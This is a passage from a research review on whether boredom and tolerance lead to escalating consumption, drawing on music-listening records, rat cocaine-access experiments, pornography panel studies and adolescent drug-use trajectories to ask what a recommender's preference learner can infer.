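Much of the satiation that experiments find is specific to what people have just consumed. After people eat one food until they choose to stop, their liking for it falls a lot, and far more than their liking for other foods. They also tire of foods that share its flavour, texture or smell. For videos, this suggests that a viewer tired of murder cases might still enjoy a video about a fraud, but perhaps not one about another murder, even with a different presenter.

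In the experiments in *Changing the Tune*, listeners heard many different pieces of music that expressed the same emotion, with no piece repeated. Their liking fell, and they then preferred music that expressed the opposite emotion. The contrasting music also moved them more, and the preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for the strength of their emotional response. They got a stronger feeling by switching from happy to sad music, or the reverse, without needing more intense music.

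People would have more reason to move to stronger stimuli if these kept their appeal for longer, but the evidence conflicts. Redden lists greater strength among the factors that speed up satiation, but notes that classic habituation research found slower habituation to stronger stimuli. In one study, people's liking for spaghetti bolognese fell more over five meals if they ate a lower-calorie version rather than the regular one.

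In a small model, boredom can lead to any of these responses without a change in taste. *Understanding Fashion Cycles as a Social Choice* (2010) assumes that each item has a fixed base value and that boredom lowers its appeal in proportion to the person's memory of having used it. People in the model cycle among items, returning to old ones as their boredom wears off.

Suppose the true-crime viewer values fraud stories at 10, art thefts at 9 and graphic murders at 7.5, and each week watches whichever is worth most to her. Watching a kind of story adds 4 points of boredom, which are subtracted from its value, and half of all accumulated boredom then wears off before the next week. She keeps alternating between frauds and art thefts and never picks a graphic murder, because one of the first two is always worth more than 7.5.

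If her page no longer offers art thefts, she watches frauds for two weeks, by which time their value has fallen to 7, and in the third week she chooses a graphic murder. She does so again in the sixth and ninth weeks. The pattern never gets worse and her base values haven't changed, although her first three weeks look alarming. She has only moved to what Galak, in an interview with Scientific American (2009), called "the next best thing". Whether that is milder, equally strong or stronger depends on what else is available.

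### What people do in listening and viewing records

*Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention* (Kapoor, 2014) is the most detailed study here of boredom in consumption records. It examines a year of listening by each of 957 users of the music service Last.fm. Kapoor removed songs that seemed to have started automatically and compared the rest with the choices of simulated listeners, such as ones who picked artists at random according to each user's average tastes.

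Real listeners were at first more likely than simulated ones to stay with an artist, but their chance of leaving rose the longer they stayed. They often came back soon after leaving. If they didn't, their chance of returning fell for a while and then rose again, which Kapoor interprets as boredom followed by recovery. Lasting differences between listeners can't easily explain the rising chance of leaving. If each listener had their own fixed chance of leaving, the most restless would go first, and the leaving rate among those who remained would fall.

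Boredom also had some connection with exploration. Across two music services, Kapoor found that somewhat under half of the artists in an average session came from outside the listener's recent favourites, and that this share was higher when a model estimated that the listener had tired of those favourites. On Last.fm, adding estimates of boredom to a measure of how varied the favourites were modestly reduced the typical prediction error, from 0.157 to 0.142 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this exploration was people going back to music they used to play, because the Last.fm analysis counted anything outside the past month's favourites as novel.

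The model inferred boredom from the gaps between plays, without asking these listeners whether they were bored, and longer gaps needn't mean boredom. *Modeling User Consumption Sequences* (2016) finds that the gaps between repeats tend to grow before people abandon an item for good, but it also reproduces the observed patterns with a simple model that doesn't include boredom.

People return to recent choices more often than we would expect if they steadily grew bored of them. In *The Dynamics of Repeat Consumption* (2014), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues studied records that included YouTube viewing, clicks on Wikipedia and visits to places. According to *RepeatNet* (2018), they found that how recently someone had consumed something best predicted whether they would consume it again. This could reflect liking, habit or convenience, and on YouTube also what the site showed people.

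*Binge Consumption of Online Content* (2017) uses Hulu viewing records to model whether viewers continued a session, whether their next episode came from the same show, and how long they stayed away between sessions. Nobody rated how violent or disturbing the shows were, so the study can't show whether viewers moved to stronger material. The music studies have the same limitation, since there's no agreed scale on which one artist is stronger than another. These records show that leaving a favourite is often temporary, but they don't show that people rarely move to stronger material.

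### What a drop in enjoyment tells a preference learner

A drop in enjoyment is weak evidence of escalation because enjoyment also tends to drop in people who are about to lose interest. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 viewers will escalate, and enjoyment of their usual videos falls for 90% of those who will escalate and 80% of those who won't. Of the 81 viewers whose enjoyment falls, 9 will escalate, or about 11%, which is barely higher than the 10% among all viewers. To judge how strong the evidence is, researchers would need to know how much more common the drop is among people who go on to escalate than among those who don't.

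The learner can reasonably conclude that this viewer currently wants less of this kind of video. It shouldn't treat that as a lasting dislike, since Redden views any measure of desire as capturing a passing state. It also shouldn't assume that more novelty will help, because *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) proposes that each user has a point beyond which further exploration stops helping, and engagement or relevance may decline.

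The woman's reaction to other mild videos would be more informative. If she is tired of calm retellings of frauds but enjoys a calm account of a kidnapping as much as ever, her boredom is specific to frauds and she has no obvious need for anything stronger. If every mild video now bores her, including kinds she has never watched, her reference point may have risen. Or she may be tired of true crime altogether, in which case graphic videos would bore her too.

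Asking her to predict her own boredom would help less. Redden describes people who expected to like an unfamiliar yogurt less and less as they ate it every day for a week, but ended up liking it more. Other people underestimate how quickly they will tire of something they are about to buy. Her rating of a video she has just watched may be imperfect, but it is probably a better guide than her prediction of what she will want next month.

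## When does tolerance turn steady use into rising use?

When people enjoy something less, they can do it less, but tolerance gives them a reason to do more because a larger amount restores the lost effect. For example, a drinker who no longer feels two glasses of wine will probably feel four. Boredom doesn't work this way, since playing a song twice as loud won't make it less boring.

A short formula helps to show what tolerance can explain. Suppose a person's mood is b before they take a drug, each unit raises it by s, and they take enough to reach a target T. The amount they take is

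D = (T − b)/s

With T = 10, b = 0 and s = 1, the person takes 10 units. Pharmacologists usually use "tolerance" to mean a fall in s, the response to the drug itself. If s halves, the person needs 20 units. They also need 20 if their baseline b falls to −10, or if their target T rises to 20. In each case, use rises to a new level and stays there. It keeps rising only if the extra units push s, b or T further in the same direction. In rats, whether this happens depends heavily on how long they can take the drug each day.

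### One hour of cocaine or six

Rats that can take cocaine for three hours a day or less usually take about the same amount every day. In 1998 Serge Ahmed and George Koob tested whether longer access would change this. After the rats learned to give themselves intravenous cocaine, 12 had access for one hour a day and 12 for six hours, over 22 sessions.

The review *Neurobiological mechanisms in the transition from drug use to drug dependence* (Koob, Ahmed and colleagues, 2003) reports that the short-access rats' intake stayed low and stable, while the long-access rats were taking significantly more by the fifth session than in the first, and their intake kept rising. Because six hours allow more cocaine than one, the fairer comparison is the first hour of each session, and the long-access rats came to take more in that hour too.

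Ahmed and Koob then varied the dose in each injection from 31.25 to 250 micrograms. Both groups took fewer injections when each one was stronger, but the long-access rats took almost twice as much cocaine at every dose. Ahmed and Koob interpreted this as a rise in the rats' "hedonic set point", the level of drug effect they were aiming for (T in the formula). The doubling alone can't establish that, since a halved s or a lower b would also produce it.

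After a month without cocaine, the long-access rats escalated again, to a higher level than before. In their follow-up, *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation* (1999), Ahmed and Koob instead cut the long-access rats back to one hour a day. The rats' intake fell very slowly and was still raised two months later. They behaved more like the modelled viewer whose reference point never recovers, so a break would have been a poor test of whether they had escalated.

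### What long sessions leave behind

A later experiment suggests why the extra hours mattered. Rats will work for a small electric current to the brain's lateral hypothalamus, and the weakest current they will work for is their reward threshold. A higher threshold means a less responsive reward system. Koob and colleagues report that thresholds rose from session to session in long-access rats but not in short-access rats or rats that had never had cocaine. Over 12 days, the long-access rats' intake rose from about 75 injections a session to 125. Their thresholds rose before their intake did, and the rats whose thresholds rose fastest also escalated most, with a correlation of 0.78.

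In another experiment, rats took a fixed number of injections, and researchers tracked their thresholds afterwards. Ten or 20 injections lowered the threshold 15 minutes later but had no effect after 2 hours. Forty lowered it at first, but it was above normal 2 and 24 hours later. After 80 injections, it was still above normal 2 days later.

These numbers fit the difference between the two groups quite well. In an experiment described in *The science of making drug-addicted animals* (Ahmed, 2012), the short-access rats took about 15 injections in an hour, too few to leave a lasting deficit. The long-access rats started at about 75, close to the amount that had after-effects for two days. Their next session began within a day, so each session started before they had recovered from the last.

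A test dose lowered the escalated rats' thresholds by as much as before. In the formula, s hadn't changed but b had fallen. The rats needed more cocaine to reach the same state, which is tolerance as defined here, but Koob and colleagues say that tolerance in the narrower sense can't readily explain the result.

### How far the schedule decides

Other laboratories have repeated the comparison many times. Ahmed counts 74 experiments on access time with cocaine, other stimulants, opiates and nicotine, and estimates that about 70% of long-access rats escalate, compared with about 12% of controls. Nicotine was the one clear exception, although *The dark side of emotion* lists it among the drugs for which long access raises reward thresholds.

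Most of the short-access rats would presumably have escalated with six hours a day, so their steady use reflected the limit on their access as much as their own tendencies. A preference learner could wrongly conclude that someone who watches videos for twenty minutes on the train every morning would keep to a steady amount if she had more time. Her viewing on the train doesn't show how much she would watch on a free evening with autoplay on.

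The six-hour session length isn't special, though. Beckmann, Gipson and colleagues (2012), in *Escalation of cocaine intake with extended access in rats*, trained rats on short sessions and then changed the session length.

| Training sessions | Later sessions | Cocaine intake in the later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | no change |
| 1 hour | 6 hours | rose |
| 10 minutes | 1 hour | rose |
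| 1 hour | 1 and 6 hours on alternate days, with a light to show which | rose on the 6-hour days only |
| 1 hour | 1 and 6 hours on alternate days, with no signal | no change |

Rats given an hour of access a day kept their use steady if they were accustomed to an hour, but increased it if they were accustomed to ten minutes. So the change in access may matter as well as the total. More surprisingly, in the last two rows, rats with the same amount of access escalated only if they could tell which kind of day it was. But these groups had only six or seven rats each.

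Rising use can level off even when access is nearly unlimited. In an experiment that Koob and colleagues describe, rats had access to heroin for 23 hours a day. Their intake rose markedly by the third week, peaked by the fifth and then stayed level, so a log started in week six would have shown only stable use. The rats had nonetheless become dependent, because an injection that blocks heroin's effects set off withdrawal.

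In most of these experiments each injection has a fixed dose, so the rats can increase their intake only by taking more injections. The woman in the true-crime example kept her hours steady and chose stronger videos. The closest match to her case is an experiment Ahmed cites, in which rats could choose the dose per injection. With long access, they gradually moved to higher doses.

The rats in the standard experiments also had nothing else to do. When Ahmed's group let rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, only 16 of 184 preferred cocaine. Most of the rats that had escalated over several weeks of long access switched to the sweet water by the second day of testing. Rats that had taken more cocaine in the past were no more likely to prefer it. Escalation is therefore different from compulsion, and how much cocaine a rat takes when it is the only reward is a poor guide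 to how the rat ranks it against other things. Likewise, how much someone watches one kind of video when it fills their page is a poor guide to how they rank it against other things.

### A raised set point, stronger wanting or less aversion

Koob and colleagues propose that heavy use leaves the reward system below its normal level, and the animal then takes more to make up for it. This explains the difference between one-hour and six-hour sessions well, but it fits less well with the results from rats that had a light showing which session length to expect that day. A rat with a lasting deficit should take more in the first hour of every session, but first-hour intake rose only on the six-hour days. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the rats were learning how to behave in each setting, as animals do with any reward.

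The main rival is the incentive-sensitisation theory. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that repeated use makes the brain's dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. The person wants the drug more, even if they like it no more than before, or like it less. This wanting comes in bursts when the person encounters a reminder of the drug, so the theory is consistent with rats taking more only when a particular light is on.

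Robinson and Berridge also point out that many people relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended. If these people took drugs mainly to escape distress, relieving it should have cured them. Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which cocaine users' symptoms after stopping were modest and fairly short-lived, with no sign of lasting mood disruption over 28 days.

The simplest version of this theory has its own problem, because if the same dose has a growing effect on dopamine, more cocaine should not be necessary. Ahmed, Lin and colleagues (2004), in *Escalation of cocaine self-administration does not depend on altered cocaine-induced nucleus accumbens*, found that escalation didn't depend on a change in the dopamine levels cocaine produces in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. This finding leaves open whether reminders of the drug had become more powerful.

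In *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026) tested this in 37 genetically varied rats. They gave each rat the same injection of cocaine at three points in the study and measured how much it ran around. By the end, 14 rats reacted more strongly than at the start and 22 less strongly, but the two groups took similar amounts of cocaine when they could press a lever for it.

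The rats' behaviour in the 15 minutes before the levers appeared did predict intake, but it predicted how soon a rat would escalate much better than how much it would end up taking. Some rats moved about a lot and kept poking their noses towards the place where the cocaine lever would come out. A combined score for this activity, taken late in a series of two-hour sessions, had a correlation of 0.61 with intake in the first five six-hour sessions. By the last four, the correlation had fallen to 0.17 and was no longer significant, because the rats with lower scores had caught up.

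The title of Ramborger and colleagues' paper goes further than this evidence. Running around is a different response from pleasure, so a rat could become tolerant to one and not the other, and the study didn't measure reward thresholds. Ramborger and colleagues say that stress, habit or craving that grows during abstinence could also explain the eagerness. They found that the eagerness increased after breaks of two to three days once the rats had moved to long sessions. That fits the higher intake after a month off in the 1998 experiment, and it's hard to reconcile with a deficit that simply fades with time.

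A third explanation for escalation is that cocaine is unpleasant at first and rats get used to this. Ahmed notes that it makes inexperienced rats anxious and that the anxiety wears off. In *Distinct populations suppress or escalate intake of cocaine paired with aversive quinine*, rats got a bitter taste along with their cocaine. One group escalated anyway, but showed as much aversion to the taste as the rats that refused the drug. The rats that escalated were evidently putting up with the taste rather than getting used to it. This is only indirect evidence about cocaine's own unpleasant effects, because getting used to a bitter taste may differ from getting used to anxiety.

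A thesis, *Presence of escalation effect in short access and long access exposure*, tested habituation by giving thirsty rats bitter water instead of a drug. The short-access rats gradually drank more, while the long-access rats got used to the taste so quickly that their intake hardly rose. This is the reverse of the cocaine pattern, so habituation probably isn't the whole explanation for cocaine. It is still a plausible explanation for rising use of graphic videos, because fear and disgust fade with repetition. Once the aversion has gone, habituation can no longer raise intake, whereas a deficit that deepens with use can keep raising it.

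### Sugar instead of cocaine

Escalation can occur without a drug, so these experiments may be relevant to videos. According to Beckmann and colleagues, Goeders and colleagues (2009) gave mice long access to a sugar solution and found that their intake escalated too. Afterwards the mice worked harder for sugar and reacted more strongly to cocaine, as animals do after their cocaine intake escalates.

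*Estradiol Facilitation of Cocaine Self-Administration in Female Rats Requires Activation of mGluR5* reports a contrasting result with sugar pellets. The rats had ten daily sessions of six hours, the same length that produces escalation with cocaine, but the number of pellets tended to fall. Fullness may have contributed, and it has no obvious counterpart with cocaine.

The schedule of access matters for sugar too. *Sugar addiction*, a review, concludes that rodents start bingeing when they get sugar intermittently, but not when they can have it at any time. The gaps seem to bring on the rise in sugar use, whereas with cocaine longer daily access does. So more access doesn't lead to escalation for every reward, and we can't infer from the cocaine experiments which schedule would be risky for a video service.

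### Do pornography users progress to more extreme material?

Researchers have tested the idea of tolerance to media most directly with pornography. According to the content progression thesis, users get used to what they watch and move on to more extreme material to get the same response. Lehmiller notes in *Do Porn Users Seek Out More Extreme Content Over Time?* that the earlier studies supporting this thesis surveyed people only once and asked them to recall how their use had changed.

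Landripet, Buško and Štulhofer (2019), in *Testing the content progression thesis*, followed male secondary-school students in and around Zagreb for two years, surveying them five times at intervals of about six months. The analysis covers the 248 students who answered at least three surveys, whose average age was 16.1 at the start. The surveys asked how often they had used pornography in the past six months, on an eight-point scale, and included two yes-or-no questions about whether the material they usually used was coercive or violent.

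The share reporting a preference for violent or coercive material was highest in the first survey, at 8.1%, and lowest in the fourth, at 4.6%, while frequency of use rose slightly over the two years. The thesis predicts the opposite for the group as a whole. Landripet and colleagues fitted a growth curve to each measure and found no significant link between the two, so those whose use grew faster were not detectably more likely to move towards such material.

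This is much weaker evidence about a minority of users. If everyone had answered every time, 8.1% would be 20 people and 4.6% would be 11, so the decline amounts to about nine answers. People who used pornography more often at the start also tended to show less of a decline, with a correlation of 0.40, and the sample was too small to analyse the heaviest users separately. Two yes-or-no questions can't detect a gradual rise in intensity, or a move to material extreme in some other way.

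Asking people to classify what they watch has a further problem. Landripet and colleagues acknowledge that participants' idea of what counts as coercive or violent may have changed as they got older. Someone used to strong material may stop thinking of it as strong, so tolerance itself could lower the reported figure. The data count against the claim that users in general progress to stronger material, but they are too limited to support Lehmiller's broader conclusion that tolerance doesn't seem to be a hallmark of pornography's effects.

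Averages can also hide rising use in some people and falling use in others. Landripet and colleagues cite an 18-month study of adolescents by Doornwaard and colleagues (2015). Use increased strongly among 22% of the male participants, who had started close to zero, and fell among 20%, who had started relatively high, while the average rose only slightly.

The best panel study of adults measures symptoms of problematic porn use rather than rising use. *Problematic porn use remains stable over time* (Dolan, 2025) describes the study, in which Engelhardt and colleagues surveyed 4,363 Americans, with an average age of 50, three times in a year. A five-item questionnaire asked about symptoms such as difficulty resisting urges. About 67% of participants scored below the threshold for possible problems every time, and 14% scored above it every time.

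The two figures leave 19% of the sample who changed category, though Dolan describes this proportion as small. About a third of the sample was above the threshold at least once, and more than half of those people were below it at another time. Some of the people who changed category will have had scores close to the threshold. The sample included extra sports bettors, so these percentages aren't national estimates.

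Stable problems fit either view of progression. The questionnaire measured people's control over their use, not how much they watched or how intense the material was. Many participants had probably been using pornography for decades, and any rise in use or intensity may have ended long before the first survey, as the rise in the heroin rats had by week six.

### Why people with problems tell a different story

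People who say they have a problem with pornography use often describe the progression that didn't appear in the Croatian panel. Many of the 67 people in *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use* did. They weren't necessarily patients, but the researchers recruited partly through recovery communities and excluded 74 other respondents for having experienced no negative consequences. The researchers say the results aren't meant to generalise.

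Both kinds of study could be right about the people they cover. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users escalate, and 30 of those 50 eventually look for help, while only 10 of the other 950 do. A study of the 40 people looking for help would find that 75% had escalated, compared with 5% of all users.

A panel of 248 ordinary users would include about 12 people who escalate. If the intensity of what those 12 watch rises by one point while everyone else's drops by a tenth of a point, the panel's average falls slightly. The researchers would find no progression, even though a therapist would see it in three out of four clients.

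Memory errors probably widen the gap. Someone trying to make sense of a problem may remember a steady increase where there were several bursts and pauses, and may attribute it to tolerance because recovery communities often do. A repeated survey avoids most of this, but people may be less willing to admit a preference in a survey run through their school than in an anonymous one about a problem they already acknowledge.

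People in both kinds of study choose their own hours, whereas the cocaine experiments assigned rats to one or six hours of access. If heavy users turn out to watch stronger material, long sessions may have raised their appetite for it, or their appetite may have grown first and led them to watch for longer.

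## Who experiments and stops, and who progresses?

Researchers can tell whether a strong appetite leads to heavy use or results from it only if they start measuring before heavy use begins. Several studies of teenage drug use come close to doing this. They assessed children in early adolescence, when most had tried little or nothing, and then recorded who tried a drug and stopped and who went on to use more.

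Many of these studies test the dual systems model. This theory holds that the brain's reward system becomes easily aroused in adolescence while the systems for self-control are still maturing, so teenagers want thrills before they are good at restraining themselves.

### Sensation seeking between 10 and 30

Psychologists usually measure sensation seeking with a questionnaire. One short version has six true-or-false statements, such as "I like doing things just for the thrill of it". In *Around the world, adolescence is a time of heightened sensation seeking*, Steinberg, Icenogle and colleagues (2017) gave it to 5,105 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, along with two computer games. In a driving game, they counted how often players went through a junction without braking. In a card game, they measured how much more often players chose to play the profitable decks at the end than at the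 start.

The combined score rose through adolescence, peaked at about 19 and then fell, with a broadly similar pattern across the countries. Self-regulation kept improving until the early to mid-20s and then levelled off. The rise in sensation seeking was small, however. On a scale where 100 points means one standard deviation on all three measures, the fitted curve is

score = constant + 0.35(age − 18) − 0.19(age − 18)²

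This puts the peak at age 18.9, with the average 10-year-old only about 15 points below it. People of the same age differ by far more.

The three measures also barely correlate with each other (0.03 to 0.07), so people who call themselves thrill-seekers are hardly more likely to run the lights. The card-game score rises as players learn which decks pay, so it partly measures learning.

Steinberg and colleagues compared people of different ages. *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* followed a group of young people over time, and their questionnaire scores peaked earlier than in that study. On a scale from 2 to 8, the average was 3.69 at age 11, 4.40 at 15 and 4.00 at 20. The age of the peak evidently varies with the measure and the sample, but both studies found a rise followed by a fall.

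A 14-year-old's growing interest in new or strong material is weak evidence of escalation, because most people that age go through a similar phase and it usually recedes. In *Modeling Trajectories of Sensation Seeking and Impulsivity Dimensions* (2018), Khurana, Romer and colleagues followed 387 adolescents from an average age of 11 to 18. Sensation seeking peaked across the whole sample, with no distinct subgroups. High sensation seeking did not predict a later substance use disorder once the analysis allowed for impulsivity.

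Substance use can also rise without an increase in sensation seeking. Folker, Peviani and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Affect, Sensation Seeking, and Adolescent Substance Use Development*, surveyed 167 American adolescents every year from about age 14 to 17. Their average use of cigarettes, alcohol and cannabis rose from 1.22 to 1.98 on a six-point scale, while their average sensation seeking stayed between 0.57 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Greater opportunity may explain part of the rise. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* notes that adults supervise adolescents less as they get older, and that cigarette and marijuana use in the United States peaks at around age 20.

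### Experimenters and progressors in Philadelphia

*Experimentation versus progression in adolescent drug use*, by Khurana, Romer and colleagues (2014), is the study that bears most directly on the difference between experimentation and escalation. They recruited 382 young people aged 11 to 13 from the Philadelphia area and assessed them four times, a year apart. At the start, they tested working memory as an indicator of executive control, the capacity to direct one's attention and hold back impulses. They also measured three aspects of impulsivity: sensation seeking, acting without thinking, and delay discounting (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later).

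Khurana and colleagues then sorted the participants by how their drug use developed and checked which of the first measurements had predicted it. Among participants high in reward seeking, weak executive control predicted early progression, while strong control predicted only occasional experimentation.

*Early Progression Vs. Experimentation with Drugs and Risk for Dependence* (Romer, Khurana and colleagues, 2016) reports the size of each group and its outcomes by ages 18 to 22. The last column below shows how much each group's risk of alcohol dependence differed from the abstainers', as a regression coefficient with an approximate 95% confidence interval.

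| Group | Share of the 382 | Approximate number | Difference in later alcohol dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstainers | 60% | 229 | (comparison group) |
| Experimenters | 10% | 38 | 0.12 (−0.37 to 0.61) |
| Progressors | 30% | 115 | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.41) |

Of the young people who used any substance during the four years, three quarters were progressors, whose use of several drugs persisted and increased. This is a reason not to assume that most early use is a passing trial.

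About 38 experimenters are too few to support the conclusion by Romer and colleagues that this group was not at elevated risk. The interval for the experimenters contains the whole interval for the progressors, so the data can't show that experimenting was safer than progressing, or that it was as safe as abstaining.

*Working Memory Ability and Early Drug Use Progression as Predictors* (Khurana, Romer and colleagues, 2017) reports on the final follow-up, in 2012, when the researchers assessed the young people for disorders involving alcohol, marijuana or tobacco. Those with weaker working memory at the start were more likely to have such a disorder. The direct coefficient was −0.36, and the indirect coefficient, through early progression in drug use, was −0.06. Early progression accounted for about a seventh of the total association.

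*Study points to better strategies to prevent drug addiction in adolescents*, a summary by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which was involved in the research, reports that early use strongly predicted a disorder only if the young person continued. It adds that those with weak working memory and strong impulses were at risk whether they started early or late, so a programme aimed at early users would miss the late starters.

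### Other tests of self-control

Self-control plays a less consistent role in other studies. In *Behavioral Control and Reward Sensitivity in Adolescents' Risk Taking Behavior*, children with weak self-control at 11 progressed further in their use of alcohol and cannabis over the next four years or more. The effect was strongest in those sensitive to reward, as the Philadelphia result would suggest. But the researchers measured sensitivity to reward at 16, at the same time as drug use, so the drugs may have increased that sensitivity.

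*The Development of Impulsivity and Sensation Seeking* followed 365 adolescents from age 13 to 16. Most had a family history of substance use disorder, and only family history and sensation seeking were directly associated with substance use at 16. *Limited Evidence of Associations Between Executive Functioning and Alcohol Involvement* studied 220 British adolescents and found that neither working memory nor the ability to stop a response predicted how much they drank, although the ability to stop a response was associated with alcohol-related problems in one version of the task used to measure it.

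Perhaps sensation seeking affects how much teenagers use, and self-control affects whether it becomes a problem. That would fit the British results, but it can't fully explain the disagreement, because the Philadelphia study measured progression by use. Folker and colleagues found that adolescents with higher sensation seeking at 14 increased their use faster up to 17, regardless of executive function. Their low-function group was the bottom quarter of 167 people, about 42, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The Philadelphia participants were also younger at the start, and control may matter more for drug use at 12 than for drinking at 16.

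Meeus, Vollebergh and colleagues (2021), in *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk*, had a much larger sample of 7,558 young Americans, with up to seven surveys between the ages of 12 and 25. They looked for groups in which impulse control and sensation seeking developed together in a particular way, and found three:

- sensation seeking stayed above impulse control at every age
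- impulse control was moderately high and increased relative to sensation seeking
- the two were about equal until middle adolescence, after which control became much stronger

The group whose sensation seeking stayed higher than their control used the most substances, which supports the idea that the balance between the two traits matters. No group followed the course the dual systems model predicts, in which sensation seeking rises above control in the mid-teens and control later becomes the stronger of the two again. The risk of substance use was associated more with a lasting difference between people than with a phase everyone passes through.

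The questions may exaggerate the connection, though. One item for impulse control was "I have to use a lot of self-control to keep out of trouble". A teenager whose drinking has got her into trouble may well agree, and would then score as having poor impulse control because of her drinking.

### Differences between people and changes within them

Most of these results compare people with one another. They show that teenagers who seek more thrills than their classmates tend to use more drugs, but not that a teenager uses more after her own sensation seeking increases.

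Folker and colleagues separated the two by estimating a level and a trend for each adolescent. Suppose a girl usually agrees with four of the six statements about thrills, but agrees with all six at 15. They used their model to test whether her drug use at 16 is above her own trend, and whether unusually high drug use in one year precedes unusually high sensation seeking the next.

Sensation seeking was linked to use only between people. Among adolescents with low executive function, negative mood was linked to use within people. When their mood was worse than usual, they tended to use more later, and when they used more than usual, their mood tended to be worse later. One would expect this pattern if use lowered a person's baseline, as Koob and colleagues proposed for cocaine in rats.

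Earlier studies that Folker and colleagues review disagree about how sensation seeking relates to substance use. A study of Chinese adolescents found that each predicted the other from year to year within the same person. A study of American adolescents linked sensation seeking to alcohol use both within and between people, and another study linked it to binge drinking only within people. The Chinese result matters most here because substance use that increases a person's later sensation seeking is the kind of feedback that defines escalation.

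Yearly surveys don't capture this well, because an adolescent's mood and drinking can both change several times between them. Lydon-Staley and Bassett (2018) argue in *The Promise and Challenges of Intensive Longitudinal Designs for Imbalance Models* that the methods used until then were poorly suited to testing change within a person, and they recommend measuring people far more often. Platforms already record behaviour many times a day, but they don't measure self-control.

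### How researchers sort people into trajectories

The experimenters and progressors, like the groups Meeus and colleagues found, come from a family of statistical methods that look for hidden classes. The simplest version assumes that everyone in class k follows the same curve, apart from random noise. For a straight line, a person's use at time t is

use(t) = a_k + b_k·t + noise

The researcher chooses the number of classes. The software then finds the curves and the class sizes that make the data most probable. It doesn't place people in classes with certainty. If s_k is the share of people in class k, and L_k is how probable a person's record would be for a member of that class, then

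probability of class k = s_k·L_k / (sum of s_j·L_j over all classes j)

To choose the number of classes, researchers fit models with one, two, three or more and compare them, often with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = p·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

Here p is the number of parameters to be estimated, n is the number of people and L is the probability of all the data under the model. A lower BIC is better, so an extra class has to improve the fit by enough to outweigh the penalty for its extra parameters.

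This procedure can find classes where none exist. Suppose 100 teenagers report how many more days a month they drink than they did a year ago. Fifty report no increase, 25 report one more day, 13 report two, 7 report three and 5 report four. In these invented numbers, each further day is roughly half as common as the last, and the group has no natural dividing line.

The data have a long tail on one side, which a single symmetrical bell curve can't fit well. A model with one bell curve has a BIC of 323, while a model with two equally wide curves, centred on increases of 0.33 and 2.68 days, has a BIC of 301 or less. That difference clearly favours two classes, and a researcher might call the upper quarter "escalators", even though the second class is there only because of the tail. Drug use usually has such a tail, as in Philadelphia, where 60% used nothing.

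Meeus and colleagues guarded against some of these errors. They required each class to include at least 1% of the sample and rejected any class that was only a slight variation on another. Going from one class to two, and from two to three, lowered the BIC by more than 9,000 each time. A drop that large shows that a single curve fits the sample badly, but it would also fit badly if people varied smoothly with no boundaries between them. About a quarter of the participants had answered only one survey, so the model estimated their trajectories, over up to 12 years, from a single point each.

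*Mind the gap*, a review of the statistics in this field, fits a related model to 362 adolescents and finds two classes, of 39 and 323. In both classes, sensitivity to reward was higher than self-control at ages 12 and 13, and lower at 14. The smaller class started with a bigger gap between the two. The classes could differ only in degree, with the 39 at one end of a continuous range.

Even if the classes are real, researchers assign people to them after seeing the outcome. In the Philadelphia study, an experimenter is someone who had tried drugs and hadn't progressed by the fourth assessment, so nobody could have applied that label when the person first tried a drug. A system that has to respond to someone's first few choices needs to know how well the information available by then predicts the class.

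Suppose 50% of progressors have weak executive control, compared with 25% of experimenters. A group of 40 users with the Philadelphia proportions would have 30 progressors and 10 experimenters. On average, 15 of the progressors and 2.5 of the experimenters would have weak control. A user with weak control would then have an 86% chance of being a progressor, compared with 67% for a user with strong control. Both figures are close enough to the overall 75% that the test would be a poor basis for treating two individuals differently.

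The labels also go out of date, because a progressor at 16 may have stopped by 25 and an abstainer may have started. The University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *Lower Dopamine May Drive Teen Substance Use that Fades with Age* (2026) describes research that followed adolescents for up to nine years and found different paths, including one in which substance use faded with age. At 16, someone on that path could look just like someone at the start of a lasting problem.

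### Does early use cause later use?

People who start using drugs early are more likely to develop problems later. On the gateway account, early use itself raises later use, which would be a case of state dependence. On the common-liability account, the same traits and circumstances lead people both to start early and to continue using. Delaying a child's first drink by a year, while changing nothing else about the child, would lower later risk if the gateway account is right and leave it unchanged if the common-liability account is right.

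According to *Baseline brain and behavioral factors distinguish adolescent substance initiators and non-initiators*, each year that someone delays their first drink of alcohol is associated with a 5–9% lower risk of alcohol use disorder. But children who start later also differ in other ways, so the lower risk could come from the delay or from those differences. None of these studies ran an experiment to separate the two explanations.

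The order of events in *Socioemotional and Executive Control Mismatch in Adolescence and Risks for Initiating Drinking* gives the gateway account more support. Over nine years of brain scans, tests and reports of behaviour, an overactive reward system and weaker control came before heavy drinking, which was then associated with deficits in control and further changes in the reward system. This looks like a loop, although young people already on a worse course might have developed those deficits anyway. The rat experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided which animals got longer access to cocaine, but heavy cocaine use is very different from a teenager's first beer.

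The best evidence for common liability comes from brain scans of children who had not yet used any substance. The Recovery Research Institute's *Does brain structure predict early substance use initiation?* describes a study in which a thinner prefrontal cortex and a larger brain, among other features, predicted who would start early. About 23% of the children had already tried a substance before their scan, but the same features predicted later initiation among the rest, and drugs can't have caused differences that were there before the first use.

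Scientific American's *Massive Study Flips Our Story of Addiction and the Brain* reports that the differences were linked to starting early, not necessarily to addiction. They may help predict who will experiment but be of little use in predicting who will progress. They also don't rule out a gateway effect, since a child can be predisposed to start and still be changed by what follows.

The Philadelphia follow-up fits a mixture of the gateway and common liability explanations. Early progression explained less than half of the link between working memory and later disorder, which favours common liability. The part it did explain might be a gateway effect, or early progression might be the first visible sign of the same weakness.

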